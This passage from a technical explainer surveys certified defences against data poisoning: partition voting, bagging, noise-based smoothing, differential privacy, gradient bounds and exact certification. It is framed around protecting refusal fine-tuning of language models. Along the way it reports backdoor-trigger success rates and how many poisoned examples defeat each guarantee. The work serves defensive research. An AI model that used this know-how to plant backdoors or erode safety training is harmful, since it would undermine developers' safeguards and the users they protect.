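Across all settings, Finite Aggregation improved on DPA's certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB. Adding a run-off to Finite Aggregation gained up to 4.79, 4.73 and 3.54 points more, respectively. Against small attacks, the run-off sometimes lowered certified accuracy slightly because it counts models that are unreliable on the given input. With 32 averaged models per shard instead of 16, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20 changes reached 47.61%. Most of this gain came from better base models, since the run-off added at most 3.70 points to averaged models on that dataset.

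### What voting costs

Training under DPA takes little compute, because each example is still in only one training set. Levine and Feizi needed about a minute and a half for each of their 50 CIFAR-10 models, or about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, and they could have split the work across several. Finite Aggregation multiplies the training time by d. With k = 250 and d = 16, Rezaei and colleagues measured 47.3 hours of training for Finite Aggregation and about three hours for DPA with a run-off. DPA with a run-off also had the higher certified accuracy against large attacks.

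After training, every model still has to process every input. Wang and Feizi reduced this computation by using narrower networks, reasoning that a model with less data needs less capacity. They divided the width of each layer by the square root of the number of shards. Training sixteen narrow models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-width model, but classifying 50,000 images still took 78 seconds instead of 14. A developer who fine-tuned 50 copies of a language model could not shrink them this way without giving up the pretrained model, and would have to run all 50 on each request.

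### One attack on many inputs

All the radii so far are computed separately for each input, as though an attacker could poison the dataset afresh for every prompt. In practice there is one training set, and the changes that alter the answer to one prompt may not affect the answer to another. Wang, Levine and Feizi describe a case with two test inputs in which the attacker has enough budget to change either answer but not both. At least one answer is therefore certain to survive, even though neither can be certified on its own.

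Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, turn this idea into a collective certificate, which bounds how many answers one attack can change across a set of inputs. They search for the r shards whose corruption would change the most answers, assuming that the attacker fully controls every model trained on a corrupted shard. The exact search can take too long on a large test set, so they also split the inputs into groups, find the worst attack on each group, and add up the changed answers. This total overstates what one attack could do, so the guarantee remains valid.

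On CIFAR-10 with 100 shards and 15 changes, separate certificates guaranteed that 4,612 of 10,000 answers would stay the same, and the collective certificate guaranteed at least 5,061. The relative gain was larger on a dataset of electricity-market records with 20 shards and one change, where the number of answers at risk fell from 142 to 85 out of 10,000.

A collective certificate would suit a developer who worries that one attack could make the model comply with many harmful requests. It guarantees that at least a certain number of prompts would stay safe but does not identify them, so someone concerned about one especially dangerous request still needs a certificate for that request.

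### Looking inside the base models

The vote-counting proofs assume that a single changed example gives an attacker complete control of a base model. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop this assumption for label flips. They calculate how many flips it would take to change each base model's vote to each other class, then find the smallest total number of flips that changes the overall result. In the example with 31 votes to refuse and 19 to comply, an attacker has to change seven votes. If each refusing model changed its vote only at the third flip, the attack would need 21 flips and the radius would be 20 instead of six. The radius is no longer limited to half the number of shards.

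This calculation can favour a small number of shards. On CIFAR-10, the median radius was 219 flips with ten shards and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 could certify some images against 1,000 flips, whereas Levine and Feizi's method certified none beyond 500.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees do not require heavy partitioning. That matters for small datasets, which cannot fill many shards, but their comparison holds the type of base model fixed. Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards, using the same image features and a different classifier. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' calculation is also exact only for infinitely wide neural networks. Real networks approach this limit as their layers get wider, so the guarantee for a real network is approximate.

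### How far the proofs lag behind known attacks

Certified radii can fall well short of the amount of poisoning that known attacks need. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) compares the two on MNIST. It reports that Finite Aggregation with k = 1,200 certifies no images once 1% of the training set is poisoned, while the best attack known at the time poisoned 3% and only reduced an undefended network's accuracy from over 99% to about 90%. The two figures measure different things, since that attack aimed to lower overall accuracy and a certificate has to withstand an attack aimed at one image.

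Wang and Feizi tested a targeted attack by planting a backdoor in their set of 1.28 million photographs, adding a black square to some images and changing the labels. With 32 poisoned images, the backdoor worked 70% of the time on a single model and 23% of the time on a vote among 16, even though a vote among 16 models can't be certified against more than eight changes. With 384 poisoned images, the vote made almost no difference, and the backdoor worked 97% of the time. A single-pixel trigger was much harder to plant. Even with 3,843 poisoned images, it worked 81% of the time on the single model but 2% of the time on the vote.

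Their explanation is that splitting the data leaves each model with fewer poisoned examples, and these attacks become less effective as that number falls, even if the poisoned share of the data stays the same. This agrees with the fine-tuning experiments on Llama, in which the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. It also suggests that voting could protect a small safety dataset against more poison than the certificate covers, though the extra protection depends on the attack.

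## How does randomising the training data give a guarantee?

Randomising the training data gives a guarantee because a few poisoned examples can affect only some of the possible random versions of the data. The developer makes many random copies of the training set by sampling or adding noise, trains a base model on each copy, and takes the models' most common answer as the output. Researchers first used this method, called randomized smoothing, against doctored test images, averaging a classifier's answers over many noisy versions of one image. To defend against poisoning, the developer randomises the whole training set instead.

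### From overlapping copies to a certificate

Suppose an attacker turns a clean dataset D into D′. Many randomised copies of D′ could equally well have come from D, because the sampling left out the poisoned examples or the noise hid the changes. The total variation distance, τ, measures how little the distributions of copies of D and D′ overlap. It is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no copy could come from both.

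One such event is that a model trained on the copy refuses a certain request. The attack can therefore change the share of models that refuse by at most τ, and the share that comply by at most τ. If a share p₁ of the models give the winning answer and a share p₂ give the runner-up, the winner is safe whenever

p₁ − p₂ > 2τ

where τ is the largest value that any attack within the threat model can produce. With 90% of models refusing and 10% complying, an attack with τ = 0.3 could at worst make the vote 60% to 40%, and refusal would still win. The argument assumes nothing about how the base models learn. Unlike Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), it doesn't even require training to be deterministic.

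### Random samples

The simplest way to randomise a dataset is to sample from it. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves a certificate for bagging, in which each base model learns from k examples drawn at random from the N available. The examples are drawn with replacement, so the same one can appear more than once in a sample.

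If an attacker replaces m of the N examples, each draw avoids them with probability 1 − m/N, and the whole sample avoids them with probability (1 − m/N)^k. Samples without poison are equally likely under the clean and poisoned datasets, so

τ = 1 − (1 − m/N)^k

The table applies this to a dataset of 1,000 examples. Poisoning cannot change the result of a unanimous vote as long as more than half of the possible samples contain no poisoned examples. The last column follows from this condition.

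| Sample size k | Avoids 1 poisoned example | Avoids 10 | Avoids 100 | Most replacements a unanimous vote can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 53.1% | 109 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 34.9% | 66 |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.5% | 0.5% | 13 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 0.003% | 6 |

A guarantee that covers the attack on Llama, in which 100 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, would require each model to learn from at most six examples. DPA has almost the same limit, since covering 100 insertions leaves it about five examples per shard.

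Bagging has a modest advantage over DPA when the vote is less decisive. Suppose each model learns from 50 of the 1,000 examples, and 90% of models refuse. Bagging certifies ten replacements, because only 39.5% of random samples would contain any of the ten, so most models would still refuse. DPA would split the data into 20 shards of 50, and ten replacements could affect ten shards. It certifies at most eight replacements, or four if it assigns examples to shards by a hash of their content, since a replacement can then affect two shards. Bagging does better because some samples contain several poisoned examples, so the replacements affect fewer models.

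Jia and colleagues also proved that their threshold is tight. For any larger attack, some learning algorithm would produce the same vote shares but give a different answer after poisoning. A developer who wants a larger radius from the same votes must therefore use some knowledge of how the models learn.

On MNIST, certified accuracy reached 91.1% against 100 modified, inserted or deleted examples, a small share of the dataset's 60,000 images. A random sample of 30 images would avoid 100 poisoned ones 95% of the time in a dataset of that size, but only 4% of the time in a dataset of 1,000.

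Random sampling can also put one example in unusually many samples. Chen and colleagues propose hash bagging, which replaces the random draw with a hash-based rule that limits how many samples any example can enter. They report that it improves robustness with almost no downside.

### How many models to train

The formula uses the vote shares over every possible sample, but there are 10¹⁵⁰ ways to draw 50 examples from 1,000, so the developer has to estimate the shares from a limited number of models and allow for sampling error. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, a range that contains the true share with a chosen probability.

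If n models all refuse a request, the developer can be 99.9% confident that the true share of refusals is at least 0.001^(1/n). With ten models, this lower limit is 50.1%, too close to half to certify even one replacement. It rises to 93.3% with 100 models and 99.3% with 1,000. For samples of 50 from 1,000 examples, 100 unanimous models are enough to certify 11 replacements, and 1,000 are enough to certify 13, the most that any number of models could certify. The method abstains when the estimate is too uncertain to establish which response is most common.

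Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment. Because false certificates build up over a large test set, they divided an error probability of 0.001 by the number of classes and the number of test images. This keeps the chance of any false certificate in the whole test set to at most 0.001. With ten classes and 10,000 images, each estimate can have at most a one in 100 million chance of error. For 1,000 unanimous models, this stricter requirement lowers the estimated vote share only slightly, from 99.3% to about 98.2%.

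### Noise on labels and inputs

Another approach keeps every example and hides the attacker's changes under noise. Rosenfeld and colleagues do this for labels, flipping each one at random with probability q. If two datasets differ in m labels, each with two possible values, any noisy copy is at most ((1 − q)/q)^m times as likely to come from one as from the other. Suppose a share η of the models comply with a dangerous request. An attack on m labels can raise that share to at most

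η × ((1 − q)/q)^m

and refusal wins as long as this is below one half. With q = 0.4, each flipped label multiplies the bound by 1.5.

Certifying many flipped labels therefore requires proof that η is tiny, which is hard to get by sampling. Even if 10,000 models all refuse, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that η is below about 0.0007, which certifies 16 flipped labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using linear regression. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs, so they can calculate a bound on the chance that random flips change the answer. If that bound showed that η was at most one in a million, the certificate would cover 32 flips and hold with certainty. Rose and Oprea note that the calculation is efficient but loose, so the true radius may be larger. The inputs can be features from a pretrained network,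 provided the suspect labels were not used to produce them.

RAB, a defence by Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to every training input. It covers attacks that move the inputs by a limited total distance, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes across the training set. That distance is

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99% to 1%, the distance is about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the certificate covers turning one black pixel white anywhere in the training set, but not two. More noise would increase the distance, but it would also make the images harder to learn from.

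BagFlip, by Zhang and colleagues, draws a random sample of the training data, then changes each label and each feature value, such as a black or white pixel, to a random value with some probability. Its guarantee assumes a limit on how many values the attacker alters in each poisoned example. The guarantee can also cover changes to the test input, so it applies to backdoors. According to Rose and Oprea, BagFlip treats the label as one more feature, so it can cover attacks on labels only if labels and features have the same number of possible values. For example, it cannot cover such attacks on black-and-white images of ten digits.

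### One framework for several kinds of noise

Each of these defences needed its own proof. The framework that Rose and Oprea published in October 2026 builds certificates from reusable parts. Its threat model has four limits:

- the number of training examples that the attacker may replace
- how far the attacker may move the input in each of those examples
- how far the attacker may change each label
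- how far the attacker may move the test input

The defender can sample the data and add noise to inputs, labels and the test input in any combination. The framework then bounds how far apart the clean and poisoned distributions can be, using a family of measures called f-divergences. Rose and Oprea mainly use hockey-stick divergences, which measure how much of one distribution exceeds β times the other and equal total variation distance when β = 1. Knowing the exact divergence for every β would give the strongest certificate that vote shares alone can support.

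The combination works by sorting the possible samples according to s, the number of poisoned examples in each. The framework bounds the divergence within each group, then averages the bounds, weighting each group by its probability. For bagging with Gaussian noise, the total variation version is

τ ≤ Σ P(s) × (2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1)

where P(s) is the binomial probability that a sample contains s poisoned examples, ε is the distance that the attacker may move each input, and Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability.

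Suppose an attacker replaces 20 examples out of 1,000, each model learns from a sample of 50, and ε equals σ. About 36% of samples contain no poison and add nothing to the sum. Another 37% contain one poisoned example, and for these the two distributions differ by 0.38. For the 19% with two poisoned examples, they differ by 0.52, and for the remaining 8%, by slightly more. The weighted average is 0.29, so refusal is safe if it leads by more than 58 percentage points. Sampling alone gives τ = 0.64, so even a unanimous vote would not be safe.

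If the attacker can also move the test input by the same distance, τ rises to about 0.50. Total variation alone would then certify nothing, but other values of β might still give a certificate.

This improvement depends on the attacker making small edits. Noise with standard deviation σ on each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image typically moves the image by 28σ, while the attacker in this example can move it by only σ. On MNIST, Rose and Oprea found that limiting each edit to a distance of 1 gave much larger certified radii than bagging alone, but the advantage almost disappeared at a distance of 2. A contractor who writes whole fine-tuning examples has no such limit, so the guarantee has to come from sampling.

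Rose and Oprea compared their framework with RAB on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, using 13,007 training images. The attacker could move training and test images by a distance of up to 1 but could not change labels. RAB had no useful certified accuracy once more than 0.5% of the training set, about 65 images, was poisoned. Their framework still certified more than 45% of test images when 2%, about 260 images, was poisoned. RAB trains every model on all the poisoned images, whereas each of the framework's models was trained on a sample of 100 images, about two of them poisoned.

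When the attacker could also change labels, heavy noise on both images and labels gave certificates for up to 3.5% of the same training set, about 455 images. Label noise improved on plain bagging only in the two tasks with two classes, the digits and a set of airplanes and birds. Rose and Oprea attribute this to each example having only one label to learn from, whereas an image remains recognisable when many of its pixels are noisy. Choosing between refusing and complying is also a two-class task, but nobody has shown that it is as easy to learn as telling a 1 from a 7.

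### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee designed to protect people whose records are in a dataset. It requires that one record have little effect on the output, which is also what a defence against poisoning needs. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

for every set of outcomes E and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example. In this definition, ε measures the influence of one example and is no longer a distance. Smaller values of ε and δ mean less influence.

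DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network privately. At each step, it takes a random batch of examples and computes how each one would change the model's parameters. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, adds the changes together and adds Gaussian noise to the total. The randomness is inside the training procedure, so the dataset needs no noise.

A rule called group privacy extends the guarantee from one example to m. The factor e^ε becomes e^(mε), and δ becomes

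δ × (e^(mε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned examples. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.1 for one example, 2.7 for ten and about 22,000 for 100. With ε = 1, it reaches about 22,000 at ten examples.

Xie, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, turn this into a certified radius. Let F₁ and F₂ be the average scores of the top two answers over many private training runs. The top answer stays the same for every attack on fewer than K examples, where

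K = (1 / 2ε) × ln[(F₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

With scores of 90% and 10% and δ = 0.00001, the radius is 10 examples at ε = 0.1 and one example at ε = 1. More decisive scores increase the radius only slowly. At ε = 0.1, scores of 99% and 1% raise it from 10 examples to 22.

For fixed scores, a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, but it also requires more noise, which brings the two scores closer together. Xie and colleagues found that moderately strong privacy improved these certificates and very strong privacy could make them worse.

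Differentially private training also limits an attack's average success, and the limit always tightens as privacy gets stronger. Suppose models trained privately on clean data refuse 98% of harmful prompts on average. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who changes ten training examples cannot reduce that average below 36%. This guarantee applies to the set of prompts as a whole, not to any particular prompt.

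They studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. This let them define privacy for a participant's whole contribution, so that K counted people instead of examples. If the same definition were applied to preference data, a hostile contractor's several hundred labels would count as one change. Training would also need more noise, to hide everything that one person supplied.

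### Private training compared with voting

Group privacy gives loose results because it extends a single pair of values, ε and δ, to cover a large attack. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the smallest possible δ for every ε. This curve, the privacy profile, consists of the same hockey-stick divergences that Rose and Oprea use. For an attack with R insertions and deletions in total, the paper calculates the profile for each of the R + 1 possible combinations and uses the worst case. It also shows that no method can certify more for DP-SGD from the vote shares alone.

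They also corrected an earlier certificate for private training by Liu and colleagues. Its proof did not account for how r examples can move the model up to r times as far as one example can.

In their May 2026 experiments, Saxena and colleagues compared private training with DPA, starting both from an image classifier pretrained on other data. Private training used eight passes of DP-SGD through the training data, while DPA used 100 shards on CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 and 200 shards on MNIST. They report better certificates than earlier work on private training, but do not claim an improvement over DPA.

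A rough calculation suggests that the two methods can give similar guarantees. Saxena and colleagues observe that, at their noise levels, each step of DP-SGD behaves much like adding Gaussian noise without sampling. Under that approximation, their CIFAR-10 settings give a radius of about 48 insertions or deletions for a vote of 99% to 1%. DPA with 100 shards gives 48 or 49 for the same vote. At 90% to 10%, DP-SGD gives about 26 and DPA about 40. Which method certifies more in practice therefore depends on how decisively its models vote.

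The framework can also extend DPA to cover triggers by adding noise to the test input. If the attacker corrupts R of N shards and the noise has privacy profile δ_b(ε), the combined profile is R/N + (1 − R/N) × δ_b(ε). The first term treats the corrupted shards as unprotected, and the second applies the noise's profile to the remaining shards.

### What noise costs on a small dataset

Private training gives a much smaller radius on a small dataset. If the batch size, number of passes and noise level stay fixed, the radius is proportional to the square root of the dataset's size under the same approximation. Going from CIFAR-10's 50,000 examples to 1,000 would reduce the radius from 48 to about seven, even if the models' vote stayed at 99% to 1%. More noise could restore the radius, but the models would then be trained on fewer examples and with more noise.

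Label noise causes a similar problem. With q = 0.4, every copy of a 1,000-example set contains about 400 wrong labels. A model may still learn a simple distinction from the other 600. If the developer also draws samples of 50 examples, each model trains on about 30 correct labels and 20 wrong ones.

Bagging does not necessarily take much computation to train. If 1,000 models each make one pass through 50 examples, they process 50,000 examples in total, the same as one model making 50 passes through a set of 1,000. Bagging needs more computation after training, because the developer has to run all 1,000 models on every request. DPA with 50 examples per model would need only 20 models.

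The smallest training set in Rose and Oprea's experiments had 10,000 images. The formulas for τ hold for a dataset of any size, but they give a useful radius only if the models agree. Experiments would be needed to measure how consistently language models refuse after learning from 50 examples each.

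## Can a single ordinary training run be certified?

A single ordinary training run can be certified, but so far only when the trained part of the model is small and training is short. The developer trains one model in the ordinary way, and a second calculation bounds the set of models that poisoned data could have produced instead. If all of those models would refuse a given request, no attack within the threat model can change the refusal. The developer does not need to split the data, add noise or keep hundreds of models in use.

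### Bounding one update

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which measures how the model's error on that example would change if each parameter rose slightly. The program then moves the parameters a short way against the average gradient:

θ ← θ − α × (average gradient over the batch)

where θ stands for the parameters and α is the learning rate.

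Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, track an interval of possible values for every parameter. The intervals start with zero width, because the attacker cannot change the model's starting point. Each step then has three parts:

1. Bound every example's gradient, allowing for any parameter values inside the current intervals and any edit the attacker may make to that example.
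2. Find the largest and smallest average gradient that an attacker could cause by poisoning up to n examples in the batch.
3. Compute the new lower end of each interval using the largest average gradient, and the new upper end using the smallest.

After the last step, the method bounds the model's output over the final intervals. It certifies an answer if that answer's lowest possible score is above every alternative's highest possible score.

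If an attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the developer has to clip each gradient to a maximum size, because a single example could otherwise have an enormous gradient. This is the clipping used in differentially private training, without the noise. The certificate holds for one starting point and one order of the data. Its budget applies to each batch separately, so the certificate covers an attacker who poisons n examples in every batch.

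### Why the intervals grow

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, its score for refusing a dangerous request. The model refuses if θ is above 0.5. All ten training examples have the label 1, meaning "refuse", and the attacker may flip one label to 0. The error on each example is half the squared difference between θ and the label, so the gradient is θ minus the label. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, and every batch contains all ten examples.

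In the first step, the average gradient is −1 on clean data and −0.9 with one flipped label. These move θ to 0.5 and 0.45, so the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.5.

In the second step, clean gradients lie between −0.55 and −0.5, and a flipped label can raise one of them to 0.5. The average therefore lies between −0.55 and (9 × −0.5 + 0.5) / 10 = −0.4. The new lower end is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, and the new upper end is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.775. The table continues the calculation.

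| Step | θ with clean data | θ with one flipped label | Interval from the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.450 to 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.650 to 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.788 | 0.713 to 0.950 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.688 to 1.094 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.872 | 0.591 to 1.250 |
| 6 | 0.984 | 0.886 | 0.416 to 1.455 |

The two real training runs never drift more than 0.1 apart, because a model with a lower score gets a larger upward update. The interval calculation doesn't track this dependence. It combines the lowest θ with a gradient that only the highest θ could produce, so the interval's width grows by half at every step, plus 0.05 for the flipped label. By the sixth step the interval extends below 0.5 and the certificate fails, although the poisoned model would still refuse with a score of 0.886. With a hundred times as much data (1,000 examples) and one flipped label,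 the certificate would last through step 17, only 12 steps longer.

The bounds are even looser for networks with many parameters, because the method picks the worst n examples separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. The bounds also tend to weaken exponentially with the number of layers.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, reduce the growth by solving each training step exactly and passing only the resulting intervals to the next step. In the one-parameter example, this would give exactly the two real values in each row. This requires solving two optimisation problems per parameter at every step, one for each end of the interval, so a layer with 10,000 parameters would need 20,000. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, also report that optimising within each step gives tighter bounds.

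### What gradient bounds have certified

Sosnin and colleagues' 2024 experiments covered two small models trained from scratch and two larger ones in which they fine-tuned only the last layers.

| Task | Examples in dataset | Part trained | Batch size | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | 2,049,280 | Network with 50 hidden neurons | 10,000 | 1 |
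| Classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | Classifier on 32 features per image | 60,000 | 3 |
| Detecting disease in retinal scans | 97,477 | Dense layer of 100 neurons | 6,000 | 2 |
| Predicting steering angles from road images | 31,573 | Dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons | 10,000 | 2 |

The retinal scan experiment is the closest match to safety fine-tuning. The researchers first trained a network without images of one rare condition, then froze its early layers and fine-tuned the dense layer on batches in which half the images showed that condition. They assumed an attacker might have mislabelled some of these new images. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 images per batch were mislabelled, a fifth of the new ones. The guaranteed accuracy was lower when the attacker could change both images and labels without limit.

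Backdoors were much harder to rule out. A trigger that could shift each pixel by just 0.009 brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50%, even with no poisoned training data. In the steering task, the bound on the error grew with the number of altered labels, and how fast it grew depended strongly on how far the attacker could move each label.

On MNIST, every batch contained the whole dataset, so training took only three updates. Even so, the method certified more than randomized smoothing only for small numbers of flipped labels, and it never beat DPA with 3,000 models. Its advantage is that it needs less computation. Computing the bounds made each step 1.3 to 2.1 times as long on three of the tasks and nearly ten times as long on the retinal scans, but the developer has only one model to run afterwards.

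The method works with an unmodified training algorithm, but Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that useful bounds often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. A developer may therefore have to choose training settings to get a useful certificate. Classification with many classes is also harder to certify than classification with two.

Gradient bounds can also provide the flip counts that Mohgaonkar and colleagues use to certify a vote. In a small CIFAR-10 ensemble, this method certified substantially more answers than counting votes alone.

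### Exact certification

The failure at step six of the example was a fault in the method, since the model was robust. A certification method is sound if every guarantee it gives is true, and complete if it gives a guarantee whenever one is true. Interval methods are sound but incomplete. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method for gradient-based training that is both sound and complete.

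One method encodes the entire training run as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker poisons it and 0 otherwise, and these variables can sum to at most n. Other variables represent the altered data and the model's parameters after every step. Constraints link all these variables by reproducing each gradient, each update and the finished model's answers to the test inputs.

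A solver then searches for the attack that causes the most wrong answers. It tracks the most damaging attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When that attack's damage equals the upper limit, the solver has found the worst possible attack and an exact certificate. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate, though perhaps a loose one.

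The experiments used only single-layer linear models and training sets of 80, 100 and 320 examples. On the set of 100, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only when the attack flipped at most five labels. Networks with more layers would need many more switches, because each ReLU (a common type of neuron that outputs zero when its input is negative) needs one for every example at every step. A network with 1,000 such neurons, trained for three passes through 1,000 examples, would need three million switches.

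Exact methods are nevertheless most needed for small datasets. In all these experiments, the earlier incomplete methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the size of the datasets.

### Replacing a wide network with a kernel

Another approach avoids following the training steps at all. A network's neural tangent kernel, Q(t, i), measures how strongly training on example i affects the output for input t. As a network's layers get wider, its kernel changes less during training, and in the limit of infinite width it stays fixed. With a suitable loss function, the network then makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), a much simpler classifier. For two classes, the SVM's answer is the sign of

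Σ yᵢ αᵢ Q(t, i)

where yᵢ is the label of training example i, either 1 or −1, and αᵢ is the weight that the example receives in training, between 0 and a chosen limit C. A certificate has to prove that no permitted attack changes this sign.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) derived a certificate for limited edits to the inputs in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) then derived an exact certificate for flipped labels in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, using a mixed-integer program with three binary variables per labelled example.

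Sabanayagam and colleagues tested it on several datasets of linked items. In a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers, one flipped label reduced certified accuracy to 79% for the most robust model and 23% for one that ignored the links. With four flips, they could not certify any individual answer. For several of the models, a collective certificate still guaranteed that more than 40% of the answers would stay the same under any one such attack.

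This program becomes impractical beyond a few hundred labelled examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid solving it by making C so small that every example receives the same weight, whatever the labels are. The attacker's best strategy is then to flip the labels of the examples that contribute most to the answer. Suppose five examples contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, totalling 9. Flipping a label reverses its example's contribution, so flipping the first lowers the total to 1 and flipping the second lowers it to −5. One flip leaves the answer unchanged but two change it, so the certified radius is one. Because the calculation needs little more than sorting, it works even for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

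For a real network, the approximation improves only slowly with width. If the narrowest layer has w neurons, the difference between the network's output and the SVM's is at most proportional to ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Widening every layer from 1,000 neurons to 1,000,000 reduces this limit only about 16-fold. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the model, so width alone does not show whether a certificate holds for a particular network. A fixed kernel also ignores any new features the network learns during training, and learning them may be the main purpose of fine-tuning.

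### Small layers and large models

The most favourable case for safety training is a small classifier on top of a frozen language model. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts through the model, records its internal activations, and trains a linear SVM on them to decide whether to refuse. The kernel of a linear SVM is the product of two inputs' features, so no infinite-width approximation is needed. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' calculation would give the exact maximum number of labels that could be flipped without changing each decision. The guarantee would assume that the attacker had not tampered with the language model or the prompts. It would also require a small C, which can make the classifier less accurate.

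If the attacker can insert examples as well, gradient bounds still apply, but the small dataset becomes a disadvantage. An attacker with 100 examples out of 1,000 controls a tenth of the data, however large the batches are. The largest attack in the retinal experiments controlled the same share, but those experiments had thousands of images per batch. It is unclear whether a safety classifier could learn enough in the few updates that the bounds allow.

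Full fine-tuning of a large language model is the hardest case to certify, because it would require intervals for billions of parameters, through dozens of layers and often hundreds of updates. LoRA would require fewer intervals, but the parameters it adds usually sit throughout the network, so uncertainty about them would still spread through the frozen layers that follow.

Wicker helped develop the gradient bounds, but he and Ghitu used voting for language models. They found that fine-tuning only part of each model made the voting system respond faster but weakened its guarantees. With gradient bounds, however, training fewer layers generally strengthens the guarantee.

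## Why are certificates harder to get from small datasets?

Certificates are harder to get from small datasets because a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a behaviour, and a small dataset holds few separate groups of that size. The effect is easiest to calculate for voting. If each base model needs n examples and the dataset has N, the developer can fill N/n shards. Even a unanimous vote can survive changes to at most half of the shards, so the radius is at most

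N / (2n)

| Examples in dataset (N) | Examples per model (n) | Shards | Largest possible radius | Radius as a share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100 | 500 | 250 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 10% |

These figures assume that ties go to the certified answer. Otherwise each radius is one lower. Replacing an example counts as two changes, so the radius of two in the last row covers a single replacement.

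The models' votes are rarely unanimous, and a split vote reduces the certified radius. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, approximate the radius as N/(2n) times the gap between the top two answers' vote shares. For 1,000 examples, the radius is five if the vote is unanimous, but three if 80% of the models refuse and 20% comply. The top row of the table matches an experiment they ran on CIFAR-10 with 500 shards. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* reports that the experiment certified no images against 250 changes.

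The share in the last column is 1/(2n), where n is the number of examples needed to learn the behaviour, whatever the size of the dataset. A behaviour that takes only five examples to learn can survive the poisoning of a tenth of its data, but in a dataset of 20 that is only two examples. The fine-tuning experiments on Llama suggest that the number of poisoned examples probably matters more than their share. Covering m changes takes at least 2nm examples. If a model needs 100 examples to learn when to refuse, covering 100 insertions takes a dataset of at least 20,000.

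Small datasets also split unevenly. A hash spreads examples over the shards roughly at random, so with 20 examples and four shards, there is about a 35% chance that at least one shard gets two examples or fewer. The model trained on that shard may vote badly, and losing one vote out of four cuts the radius from two to one.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The N/(2n) limit applies to voting, and a cleverer method might beat it. Wang, Levine and Feizi conjecture that no method can beat it by much. Take one input, and let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method gets that input right with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The Lethal Dose Conjecture is that, whatever method the developer trains on N examples, an attacker can make its answer no better than a random guess by inserting and deleting, on average, at most

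c × N/n

examples. The constant c does not depend on N or n. The attacker knows what clean data look like in general, and the method has to learn from its data, which rules out a model that always refuses.

The intuition comes from sampling. If an attacker poisons N/n of the N examples in a dataset, a random sample of n will contain one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs n examples for the task will therefore often draw a sample that includes poisoned data.

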